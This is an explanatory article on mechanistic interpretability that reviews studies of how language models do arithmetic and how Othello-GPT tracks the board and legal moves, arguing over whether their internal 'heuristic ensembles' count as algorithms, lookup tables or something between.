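# Heuristic Ensembles in Neural Networks: Between Algorithm and Lookup Table

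## What counts as an algorithm, a lookup table and a heuristic in a trained network

A heuristic ensemble is a collection of simple, overlapping rules inside a trained neural network. Each rule narrows down the answer a little, and their contributions add up to a choice. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour through its internal computations, have described such ensembles in language models that do arithmetic and in a network trained on games of Othello. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, called the arithmetic version a "bag of heuristics" and placed it somewhere between a robust algorithm and memorization. There is disagreement about whether anything can lie between the two, much of it over what the words mean.

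### One subtraction, solved three ways

An algorithm is a short procedure, stated independently of particular inputs, that gives the right answer across a whole class of inputs. The column subtraction that children learn is an example. To compute 226 − 68, one works from right to left. In the units column, 6 is smaller than 8, so one borrows ten and gets 16 − 8 = 8. This leaves 1 in the tens column, which is smaller than 6, so one borrows again and gets 11 − 6 = 5. That leaves 1 in the hundreds column, so the answer is 158. The same few instructions also work for forty-digit numbers that nobody has ever written down.

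A lookup table stores each input-answer pair separately. To find 226 − 68 in a subtraction table, one looks up the row for (226, 68) and reads off 158, without doing any arithmetic. If that row is missing, the rows for (226, 67) and (226, 69) don't help. The essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* (a GLUT is a "giant lookup table") gives the example of a program that needs products of numbers from 1 to 100. The programmer can write a multiplication procedure or store 10,000 products in advance.

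For three-digit addition the table is larger. A sum of *s* arises from *s* + 1 ordered pairs of non-negative integers, from 0 + *s* to *s* + 0. The number of pairs whose sum is at most 999 is therefore

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,000 = 500,500,

and storing every such addition takes that many entries. Subtraction takes exactly as many, because each subtraction with a non-negative answer is one of those additions run backwards. Raise the limit to 9,999 and the count becomes 50,005,000, while the column method stays the same length. Clever encoding does not rescue the table: as *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out, even a maximally efficient code for the entries still grows with their number. Description length, the size of the shortest account that reproduces what a mechanism does, puts a measure on this difference.

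A few simple rules can also reach 158 together, without the procedure or the table. Suppose one rule gives a point to every number between 150 and 180, because 226 minus something near 70 falls in that range. Another gives a point to every number ending in 8, because 6 − 8 gives a last digit of 8 whatever the other digits are. A third gives a point to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, because 226 leaves 1 and 68 leaves 2, so their difference must leave 2. Here is the tally for a few candidates.

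| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No other number gets three points. The range rule is based on a component that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3-8B, an open language model from Meta. The component responds strongly to subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180. The other two rules are invented for this example, though Nikankin and colleagues also report patterns involving last digits and remainders.

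Each of these rules is a heuristic, a simple rule that fires on a pattern in the input and favours a set of answers without determining the answer alone. A heuristic ensemble is a group of heuristics whose contributions are added to select an answer.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) define a heuristic differently in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They studied questions such as whether 110 cm is larger than 1.2 m, and they count a rule based on a simple cue as a heuristic if it disagrees with the correct rule on at least one input. "Pick the larger numeral" is a heuristic because it wrongly picks 110 cm. Their ensemble is a weighted sum, *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*c*ₘ, where each *c* is a cue and each *w* its weight. Their definition of a heuristic depends only on the task, so one can apply it without examining the network's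 internals. Nikankin and colleagues instead classify each part of the network by the inputs that activate it and by what it then contributes.

An algorithm differs from a lookup table in how much the answers to different problems have in common. Column subtraction also relies on a few remembered facts, such as 16 − 8 = 8, but each fact is used in an enormous number of problems, whereas a row of the big table is used in only one. The rule about answers ending in 8 falls in between, since it applies to about a tenth of all subtractions. A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* illustrated the difficulty of classifying such cases with a program that computes the remainder of its input and then looks the remainder up. It is unclear whether that program is a table or a function. The reply accepted that there is a spectrum of programs but maintained that a table is structurally different because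 one can point to the row that contains a given input and its output.

### How a transformer arrives at a number

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (Llama 3-8B has 32), and each layer adds to the vector at each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the running total as a shared channel called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the initial vector plus everything the components have added so far.

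Two sorts of component do the writing. Attention heads move information between positions. In the prompt "226 − 68 =", they carry information about both numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce the next token. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work on one position at a time and consist of neurons, more than 14,000 per layer in Llama 3-8B. A neuron has an activation, which depends on how well the incoming vector matches a pattern fixed in training, and a vector of its own that it writes in proportion to that activation. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

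*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where the activations *a* change with the input and the written vectors *v* do not. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) likened this to a memory with keys and values, in which the key captures a pattern in the text and the value favours the tokens that tend to follow it. A neuron so described looks a good deal like a heuristic. But every MLP neuron has this form, whatever the network as a whole computes.

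After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, many neurons can each raise the logit of "158" slightly, and these increases add up.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) analyzes features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction or learned unit in a network's activity that represents a recognizable property, and it need not correspond to a single neuron.

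Much of the arithmetic research uses Llama 3 because each integer from 0 to 999 is a single token. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) chose the family for the same reason in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* The prompt "226 − 68 =" has four tokens, and the whole answer appears in one step at one position, so a researcher can compare 1,000 candidate answers by reading 1,000 logits. In GPT-J and Pythia, two older open models, integers are single tokens only up to about 520. Sasaki and colleagues note that Qwen3 mostly splits numbers into single digits.

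A model that receives "226" as one token would have to recover the digits 2, 2 and 6 before it could subtract in columns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that studying a model with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions.

### How researchers test what a component does

A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task. Researchers find one by intervening on the network as it runs.

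Activation patching measures what a component contributes by replacing its activity with its activity on another input. For example, one can run the model on "21 + 17 =", save the output of a particular MLP layer, insert it while the model processes "226 − 68 =", and check whether the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activity from an Italian version of the sentence locates components that deal with the language.

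Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activity to zero or to its average. For example, researchers can ablate the neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 and check whether the model still produces 158. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for a neuron.

Redundancy complicates both methods, and a heuristic ensemble is redundant almost by definition. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit whose output is correct if either component A or component B works. Corrupting only one of them changes nothing because the other still produces the correct output, so an experimenter who corrupts one component at a time may conclude that neither matters. Restoring either component in an otherwise corrupted run shows that it matters, but this procedure misses components that work only in combination.

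Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the proposed circuit is left intact. The usual formula sets the floor at the performance of a model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − floor) / (full model − floor).

If the full model scores 1.0 on subtraction prompts like 226 − 68, the floor is 0.2 and the circuit alone scores 0.9, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2), or about 0.88. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that scores for well-known circuits vary greatly with the ablation method. Even a perfect score establishes only which components matter, not whether they carry out a procedure, look up answers in a table or add up heuristics.

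A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. One might train a probe on thousands of solved problems, then test at each layer whether it can recover 158 from the vector at the equals sign. Success shows that the information is present but not, as Barez and colleagues stress, that the model uses it, because a vector can hold information that no later component reads. A sufficiently flexible probe may even compute the quantity itself. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how well it does. Another is to erase the probed information and check whether the model's answers get worse, although a redundant network may still answer correctly.

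### Three contrasts that come apart

Nikankin and colleagues ask whether a network relies on robust algorithms that generalize or on memorized training data. This question combines three contrasts: how the network's method is structured, how accurate it is and how widely it applies.

Structure concerns whether one procedure produces the answer or many rules contribute to it separately. In column subtraction, the units column produces a borrow that the tens column uses. The borrow is a shared intermediate result, one internal quantity that some components compute and others read. In the tally for 158, no rule uses another's result, and their contributions are combined only in the total.

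Accuracy is a separate matter. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten and then subtracting, 230 − 70 = 160, is a single short procedure, and it usually gives the wrong answer. A set of many rules can be exact. The three rules in the example are not quite exact, because if the answer had been 150, they would have tied it with 180, which also ends in 0 and divides by 3. The tally would single out the right answer to every subtraction in the table if the range were shortened to 150–179, further ranges of thirty covered the rest of the numbers up to 999, and there were a rule for every last digit and every remainder. That makes 47 rules (34 for ranges, 10 for last digits and 3 for remainders) in place of 500,500 rows, provided that each rule fires exactly when it should. This condition is demanding for the range rules, because telling 179 from 180 takes nearly as much work as finding the answer.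 Each of the 47 would still be a heuristic under the definition of Sasaki and colleagues, who also allow that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

Reach is whether a mechanism works beyond the cases seen in training. A lookup table gives exact answers only for the cases it stores. The 47 rules would handle a subtraction that never occurred in the training data, but they stop working at 1,000, where the column method still works. So a correct answer to an unseen problem is evidence against a pure lookup table, but it does not show whether the network uses an algorithm or an ensemble of heuristics.

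Nikankin and colleagues consider the ensembles they found a distinct kind of solution, neither algorithm nor lookup table. A rival view is that such an ensemble is an algorithm researchers have not yet recognized, and the heuristics are the parts of it found so far. Others hold that the division between the three is not sharp, because one mechanism can contain stored entries, heuristics and general structure at once.

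## The case for a third kind: arithmetic neurons in Llama and Pythia

The claim that a heuristic ensemble is a distinct kind of solution rests largely on a study of arithmetic in four open language models. Nikankin and colleagues released the study in October 2024 and published it at ICLR 2025. They asked whether such models use a general algorithm, such as column addition, or recall answers from their training data. They concluded that the models instead combine many memorized rules.

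On this view, the model has memorized rules rather than individual problems, and the rules act in parallel rather than as steps in a procedure. Nikankin and colleagues add that a genuine algorithm would be robust, while Llama 3-8B gets 3% of its additions and 16% of its multiplications wrong. This is their weakest argument, because a short procedure can also be inexact, such as one that rounds numbers before subtracting them. The rest of their case depends on what they found inside the models.

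### From the prompt to the circuit

The four models were Llama 3-8B, Llama 3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all without extra training on arithmetic. Every prompt had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and a single-token answer. Division was whole-number division, so 45 ÷ 4 should give 11. For each operation, the researchers used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the circuit they describe is the one behind its correct answers.

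To find the components that matter, they applied activation patching to one MLP layer or attention head at a time. When they inserted activity from "21 + 17 =" into the run on "226 − 68 =", they scored the component by

effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)],

where P is a probability before the swap and P\* the same probability after it. Suppose that a swap raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and cuts that of 158 from 90% to 45%. The two terms are then 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5.

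Few attention heads in Llama 3-8B scored highly. Three of them are used in all four operations, and each copies either the first number, the operator or the second number to the position of the equals sign. Six of the model's 1,024 heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20. The MLP layers matter more. The first one processes each number separately and adds information about its simple properties to its vector. For example, one neuron in this layer responds to numbers above 100 and another responds to numbers ending in 8, so in "226 − 68 =" the first should respond to 226 and the second to 68.

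The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 on average, with a low of 0.90 for multiplication. This test is less demanding than it looks because the researchers removed only attention heads, keeping every MLP layer in the circuit at this stage. They also measured performance by dividing the correct token's logit by the highest logit, and that ratio can be high when the answer is wrong. If the correct answer is 158, with a logit of 19, and 157 has a logit of 20, the model answers 157, yet the ratio is 0.95. The result does show that very few heads need to carry information to the equals sign.

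Nikankin and colleagues then used linear probes to find where the answer first becomes readable. They trained a probe at every layer and position to pick the correct answer from 1,000 candidates, and tested it on held-out prompts. The probes recovered the answer with high accuracy only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32. Since the circuit consists almost entirely of MLP layers from that depth on, the researchers inferred that these layers write the answer. Naganna and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3-8B, where probe accuracy passed 50% at layer 19 and peaked at 92% at layer 29. If votes accumulate, the answer should become clearer over several layers, as it did here, but a procedure that takes several layers to finish could produce the same curve.

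The researchers patched neurons in the later layers one at a time and found that very few had much effect. When they kept the 200 most influential neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activity of the others with its average, the circuit remained highly faithful. Each operation has its own set of neurons, but any two sets share, on average, 54% of their combined neurons. The experiment left the MLP layers before layer 16 intact, so it shows only that 200 neurons per layer suffice for the late part of the calculation.

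These numbers show that Llama 3-8B can't be using the simplest kind of lookup table, with a separate neuron for each problem. Two hundred neurons in each of 16 layers make 3,200. Numbers up to 300 give 301 × 302 / 2 = 45,451 subtractions with a non-negative answer, or about 14 for every neuron, and the model gets 96% of them right.

### What the neurons respond to

To learn what a neuron does, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. They then used the logit lens, which converts a vector from inside the network directly into token scores, to see which numbers get high scores from the neuron's output vector.

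Some neurons respond to a combination of both numbers and promote answers that fit. The researchers call these direct heuristics. The neuron for answers between 150 and 180, for example, raises the logits of tokens in that range. Other neurons respond to only one number, and the tokens they promote often make no sense as answers. One in layer 16 responds during multiplication when the second number is below 100 and ends in 1, such as 21 or 61, yet the tokens it promotes most include 844, 848 and 873. The researchers call these indirect heuristics and think they supply information to later neurons.

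By inspecting the plots, they arrived at five types.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example from Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | In addition, answers from about 240 to 270; favours 254, 255 and 253 |
| Modulo | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | In multiplication, multiples of 13; favours 585, 936 and 546 |
| Digit pattern | The digits of a number or the answer match a template | In addition, answers with 6 in the tens place; favours 164, 163 and 464 |
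| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction; favours 0 |
| Multi-result (division only) | The answer is one of two to four unrelated values | Answers of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The researchers matched neurons to heuristics automatically. To test a neuron for the rule "answer between 150 and 180", they would list the 4,216 subtractions of numbers up to 300 that satisfy it, then the 4,216 subtractions on which the neuron contributes most to the correct answer. If at least 60% of the problems, here 2,530, appear on both lists, they label the neuron with that rule. A neuron can have several labels. By this method, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one heuristic.

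The 91% figure depends on some generous choices. At a threshold of 0.6, up to 40% of a neuron's strongest prompts can fall outside its label. There are also many candidate rules, and the modulo type alone has 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number and for the answer. Nikankin and colleagues had no neurons with known roles to calibrate the threshold against, so they set it after estimating the rate of false matches by hand. They acknowledge that people devised the categories and that a model may rely on abstractions people wouldn't recognize. The 9% of neurons without a label might also belong to the ensemble. Nikankin and colleagues also list the multi-digit tokens as a limitation.

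The rules about answers are harder to explain. A neuron that detects an answer between 150 and 180 has in effect done a rough subtraction, and such neurons are not rare. Naganna and colleagues, who classified neurons by the same method, found that 1,813 of their labels for addition concern the answer and only 406 concern a single operand. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that later neurons build on the simple properties that the first MLP layer detects, but they don't trace how a neuron comes to respond to a range of answers. The neuron may combine those properties itself, or it may respond to an answer that other parts of the network have already computed, as researchers who think that models add numbers on a helix would expect.

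### How crude rules single out 158

The earlier tally for 158 combined a range from 150 to 180, a last digit of 8 and a remainder. Suppose a neuron that votes for every number from 120 to 165 replaces the remainder rule. The two ranges overlap from 150 to 165, and 158 is the only number there that ends in 8, so it alone gets three votes. Twenty other numbers get two, including 157, which lies in both ranges, and 168, which lies in one range and ends in 8.

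The new rule is also illustrative, and nothing indicates that Llama combines these three rules. But the example shows how two imprecise ranges can be more precise together, and what happens when a rule is missing.

| Rule removed | Numbers with the most votes |
|---|---|
| None | 158 |
| Ends in 8 | All 16 numbers from 150 to 165 |
| From 120 to 165 | 158, 168, 178 |
| From 150 to 180 | 128, 138, 148, 158 |

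With only three rules, removing any one of them produces a tie. A fourth rule that favoured numbers with 5 in the tens place would prevent all of these ties except the one among numbers from 150 to 165. It would narrow that tie to ten numbers. An ensemble with enough overlapping rules could lose any one of them and still give the right answer.

### What happens when researchers remove the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the causal role of the heuristics in two ablation experiments. In one, they removed a single heuristic at a time. For a heuristic such as "the first number is even", they took 100 correctly solved prompts that fit it, like "226 − 68 =", and 100 that don't, like "225 − 68 =". They then set the activation of every neuron labeled with that heuristic to zero. On the prompts that fit, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on the others.

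Even after losing a relevant heuristic, the model still solved about two thirds of the problems. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons don't activate on every prompt where their rule applies. Each prompt also activates several kinds of heuristic, so the remaining ones can make up for the loss. The second reason is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute with this experiment, since redundancy could explain almost any small drop.

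The other experiment deals with this by removing many heuristics together. For each correctly solved prompt, the researchers used the two numbers and the answer to determine which heuristics should apply. They then ablated the neurons that best matched those heuristics and, for comparison, ablated the same number of random neurons whose labels didn't fit the prompt. In all four models, accuracy dropped much further when they removed the matching neurons. The effect was stronger in Llama 3-70B than in Pythia or GPT-J.

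This is the best evidence in the study, because the labels predicted which neurons a given problem needs. If the labels were arbitrary, the two groups of neurons would have mattered about equally. The result is weaker evidence against a hidden algorithm. If the network computed 158 by some procedure and then used these neurons to turn the result into a token, removing the neurons for answers between 150 and 180 and for answers ending in 8 would ruin the output just as thoroughly.

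### Why the model sometimes gets it wrong

If an ensemble of heuristics produces the answers, it should also account for the errors. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the ensemble might fail because it has too few heuristics for a particular problem or because the relevant heuristics give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 prompts that Llama 3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong.

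On average, the failed prompts had more associated heuristic neurons than the solved ones, so the wrong answers did not come from a shortage of these neurons. The researchers also summed the heuristic neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct token, accounting for how active each neuron was and how strongly its written vector favoured that token. This total was slightly lower for the failed prompts.

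In the voting example, suppose the neuron for answers ending in 8 responds at four tenths of its usual strength. Then 158 has 2.4 points, and 157 still has 2. If an unrelated neuron adds half a point to 157, the model answers 157, even though every rule that should have applied did.

The difference in support was small, and 50 prompts of each kind are not many. A lower total for the correct token is also close to what we would expect from any wrong answer, because the model answers wrongly exactly when another token has a higher logit. The more informative finding is that the number of rules that apply to a problem doesn't predict whether the model will solve it.

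### How the heuristics develop during training

A model might first learn arithmetic in some other way and acquire its heuristics later. To look for an earlier mechanism, Nikankin and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B, which has publicly available copies from many points in training. They analyzed the final version, at step 143,000, and earlier versions at intervals of 10,000 steps, back to step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance.

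The final set of heuristics developed gradually during training, with more neurons in their final roles at each later checkpoint. Earlier checkpoints also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their roles, but these mattered less. The neurons that kept their roles accounted for an average of 79% of the total contribution of heuristic neurons at each checkpoint. At every checkpoint, removing the heuristic neurons associated with a prompt reduced accuracy, and removing 25 per layer reduced it almost to zero.

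Nikankin and colleagues conclude on their project page that a separate, algorithm-based mechanism is "unlikely". The experiment is evidence against a backup in other neurons, because a backup should have kept some answers correct. But it can't rule out an algorithm that runs through the same neurons.

Pythia is also poor at arithmetic. The final version solves 30% of additions, 27% of multiplications and 4% of subtractions. It solves 75% of divisions, but half of the division problems have the answer 0. The analysis therefore traces how a weak model learned to solve some problems, and it starts after the model had already acquired much of its final ability. It is unknown whether Llama 3-8B, which solves 97% of additions, developed in the same way.

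### The same neurons in word problems and code

All of this evidence comes from bare sums. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues reported that accuracy depends heavily on whether the same calculation appears in symbols, in a word problem or in Python code. Llama 3-8B solved 75% of 2,520 multiplications in symbols, 97% in Python and 65% as word problems. The much smaller Llama 3.2-1B solved 21% in symbols and 73% in Python.

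The researchers wanted to know whether a model fails in one format because it uses different neurons there or because it uses the same neurons in a different state. For each format, they identified the most influential neurons from layer 16 on in Llama 3-8B, then took those that appeared in all three sets. When drawn from the top 100 to 500 in each layer, the shared neurons alone preserved nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, with all the attention heads and the earlier layers left intact.

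They then transplanted activity between formats. For example, if a model got "14 × 23 =" wrong but solved the same multiplication in Python, they would record the activity of the shared neurons during the Python run and insert it at the last position of the failed run, leaving everything else unchanged. Transplanting the activity of about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. In division, activity from word problems repaired about 90% of failures, while results with activity from code varied more. Using randomly chosen neurons instead repaired almost no failures.

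A high repair rate is not very surprising, because these neurons write the answer and the donor run had the right one, so the transplant largely supplies the failed run with a finished result. Still, the repair locates the fault earlier in the network, where something had put working neurons in the wrong state.

Naganna and colleagues also asked whether a shared neuron plays the same role in every format. They grouped the heuristics into families, such as "range of the answer" or "remainder of an operand". On average, 31% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same set of families in all three formats. The figure ranged from 54% for addition, where chance would give about 5%, to 20% for multiplication. A looser measure, the overlap between a neuron's families in two formats, averaged 0.75. Part of the disagreement may come from the labels, since one borderline label is enough to prevent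 an exact match.

At first, this reuse seems to fit an algorithm better than a set of unrelated rules. If a model had learned its rules from scattered pieces of text, we might expect it to have one set for equations and another for Python. Instead, after processing by the earlier layers, three very different texts activate the same neurons. One part of the network appears to extract the numbers and the operation, while another does the calculation.

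But the calculating part could still be an algorithm, a lookup table or an ensemble of heuristics. A printed multiplication table works equally well for a word problem and for a line of code, once somebody has worked out which two numbers to look up. The three kinds differ in how they treat different numbers, whereas Naganna and colleagues kept the numbers the same and varied the wording. Their results rule out separate ensembles for separate formats but leave open whether the rules in the shared ensemble are related to one another.

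### Better mathematics since 2024

Nikankin and colleagues also suggested that, because the models lacked an algorithm for arithmetic, improving their mathematics might require "fundamental changes to training and architectures". They doubted that it would be enough to adjust a trained model with methods such as activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the network's activations as it runs.

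Models have become far better at mathematics since then, and their training has changed. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Its architecture may also have changed. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Astra passes its data through the same layers several times, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Raschka thinks the report is very likely correct but attributes the model's performance mainly to better training methods and data.

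The suggestion about training has broadly held up, but this doesn't show that the new training replaced the heuristics with an algorithm. A model that writes out its work can do column subtraction in text. It writes that 16 − 8 = 8, notes the borrow, and then uses that note when it works on the tens. The text follows an algorithm and stores the shared intermediate results, but each step requires only a small calculation that an ensemble of heuristics could perform. Nikankin and colleagues studied how a model produces one token, whereas a reasoning model's score depends on the thousands of tokens it writes.

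*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) separates the two with an experiment in which models learned to multiply five-digit numbers from training examples, only a quarter of which included written steps. When a model always chose its most likely next token, its accuracy stayed near zero. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, accuracy in some runs jumped to about 25%, the same as the share of examples with written steps. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100%, and the answers became longer. This suggests that the model could already multiply when it wrote out the steps, and that reinforcement learning made it write them out every time.

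Other measurements also suggest that models do much of their arithmetic in written steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models without extended reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication and division. Reasoning models did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), reasoning models used an average of 2,702 tokens per attempt to add numbers of one to ten digits.

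A closer comparison requires models that answer without writing anything first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports such tests (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on 500 arithmetic questions. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 39% and Astra scored 77%. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, which adds no information about the problem, raised Astra's competition mathematics score by another 12 percentage points. The extra tokens apparently gave the network room for more computation than a four-token prompt like "226 − 68 =" allows.

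These newer models do arithmetic perfectly in a single step, so the argument that models must lack an algorithm because they make mistakes no longer applies to them. Their accuracy doesn't show how they get the answers, since a sufficiently complete set of heuristics would also score 100%. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiments on GPT-6 Astra's neurons, but OpenAI has not released the model's weights.

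## The case for a third kind: move rules in Othello-GPT

Nikankin and colleagues found that 91% of the neurons matched some rule, but they could not measure how much of arithmetic those rules cover because they had no list of the heuristics a model needs. The board game Othello has such a list. A move is legal if it completes one of 1,036 patterns of discs, so researchers can check a network trained on the game against every pattern. A team did this in July 2024 and concluded that the network had most likely learned a bag of heuristics.

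### The game and the network

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, starting from four discs in the centre. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps a straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. Rows are labelled with letters and columns with numbers, so A4, B4, C4 and D4 run down the board from the top edge. If A4 is empty, B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black, black can play A4 and flip B4 and C4.

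In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. Its only input is the sequence of squares played so far, from which it predicts the next one. Because the games are random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The training data include no description of the board, colours or captures. Yet on new games the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

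Memorized games can't explain this result. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Finding the legal moves requires knowing which discs are where. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activity. Nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, but linear ones never got below 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player who moves next ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes for these categories reached 99.6% accuracy.

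Nanda and colleagues also edited the board inside the network by adding a vector that turns a square from "theirs" to "mine". If later layers use this board, the network should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Measured against those moves, its predictions averaged 2.7 errors per position without the edit and 0.1 with it. The board is therefore a shared intermediate result, like the borrow in column subtraction. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that seven other language models also learn the board layout from Othello games, and Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found that a network trained on two variants of the game uses largely the same board representation for both.

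None of this explains how the network gets from the moves to the board, or from the board to the legal moves. The 2024 team studied both steps.

### From the moves to the board

A person would replay the game, turning over the captured discs after every move. Each update depends on the previous one, so, as Nanda and colleagues point out, a network that did this would need as many layers as there are moves. A game can have 60 moves and Othello-GPT has only 8 layers, so it must use a method that works largely in parallel.

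Finding the occupied squares is the easy part because a disc never leaves the board. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, one of the team's working notes, reports that each of the 60 playable squares has a first-layer neuron that activates when a player has just moved there. One attention head brings in the previous move, another the move before that, and others appear to cover the rest of the game. The same heads serve every square. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention heads.

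Colour is harder, because a disc can change sides many times. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows square C4 through the layers, numbered 0 to 7, just after a player has moved at A4. After layer 0, the probe gave "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability. After layer 1, it correctly read "theirs". The biggest contribution to this change came from a single neuron, number 421 in layer 1, which appears to follow a rule:

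*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".*

In the example above, the rule gives the right result. Black has just captured B4 and C4, and white moves next, so from white's side all three discs are "theirs".

The network checks B4 through neuron 377 in layer 0, which suppresses neuron 421 when B4 is empty. If B4 has already been played, three attention heads switch neuron 377 off and the rule can apply. The note does not trace the corresponding check for C4.

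The rule doesn't depend on the colours of the discs, so it can be wrong. Suppose black plays A4 and captures discs along the top row, while B4 and C4 stay white. Those two squares are still "mine" for white, but neuron 421 marks them as "theirs". In 13 of 50 test games, at least one of the two squares was not "theirs" after the move at A4. In six of these games, one of the squares was empty and the neuron didn't fire, as the rule requires. In the other seven, at least one was "mine" and the neuron fired anyway.

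The neuron fired in 44 games and was right about B4 and C4 in 37 of them. Later layers corrected all seven mistakes. In one of those seven games, where both squares were "mine", the probe classified them as "theirs" after layer 2, was inconclusive after layer 3 and classified them as "mine" after layer 4. The neuron is therefore a useful clue, but other components need to outweigh it when it is wrong.

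The rule is also only one clue among several, accounting for 20–25% of the change at C4 between layers 0 and 1. Two other neurons that push squares below A4 towards "theirs" supply another 30% of what the layer's neurons contribute. The 2024 team found that the rule does not carry over to other parts of the board, whereas a general procedure for captures would treat A4 and A5 alike.

This is a good example of a heuristic, but only one. In the note, the team conjectures that many similar rules produce the whole board. Their evidence is that the probe's readings for many squares rise and fall through layers 0 to 4, as they would if unreliable rules were accumulating. But a procedure that refines a rough draft of the board could produce the same fluctuations.

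### From the board to the legal moves

The list of patterns makes the second step easier to test. Each playable square has between 15 and 18 patterns that would make a move there legal, such as "A4 empty, B4 and C4 theirs, D4 mine". The team looked for neurons that respond to one or more patterns for the same move and scored them on 60,000 positions. The score was F1, which combines precision *P* (how often the pattern is present when the neuron is active) with recall *R* (how often the neuron is active when the pattern is present):

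F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A score above 0.99 requires both to be nearly perfect, and 610 neurons achieved it. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns, or about 779 of the 1,036. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%, leaving about 97 patterns without a neuron.

These neurons are much more reliable than the rule about A4. A neuron that fires only when a move is legal implements one piece of the exact rule, so it is hardly a rule of thumb. The reason to doubt that the network has an algorithm is that it has separate neurons for separate squares, whereas a programmer would write one instruction for checking a line and apply it in eight directions from every square. But a short procedure might also look this repetitive when it runs in parallel.

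The team also ablated the pattern neurons. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. The effect is small, perhaps because other neurons cover the same patterns.

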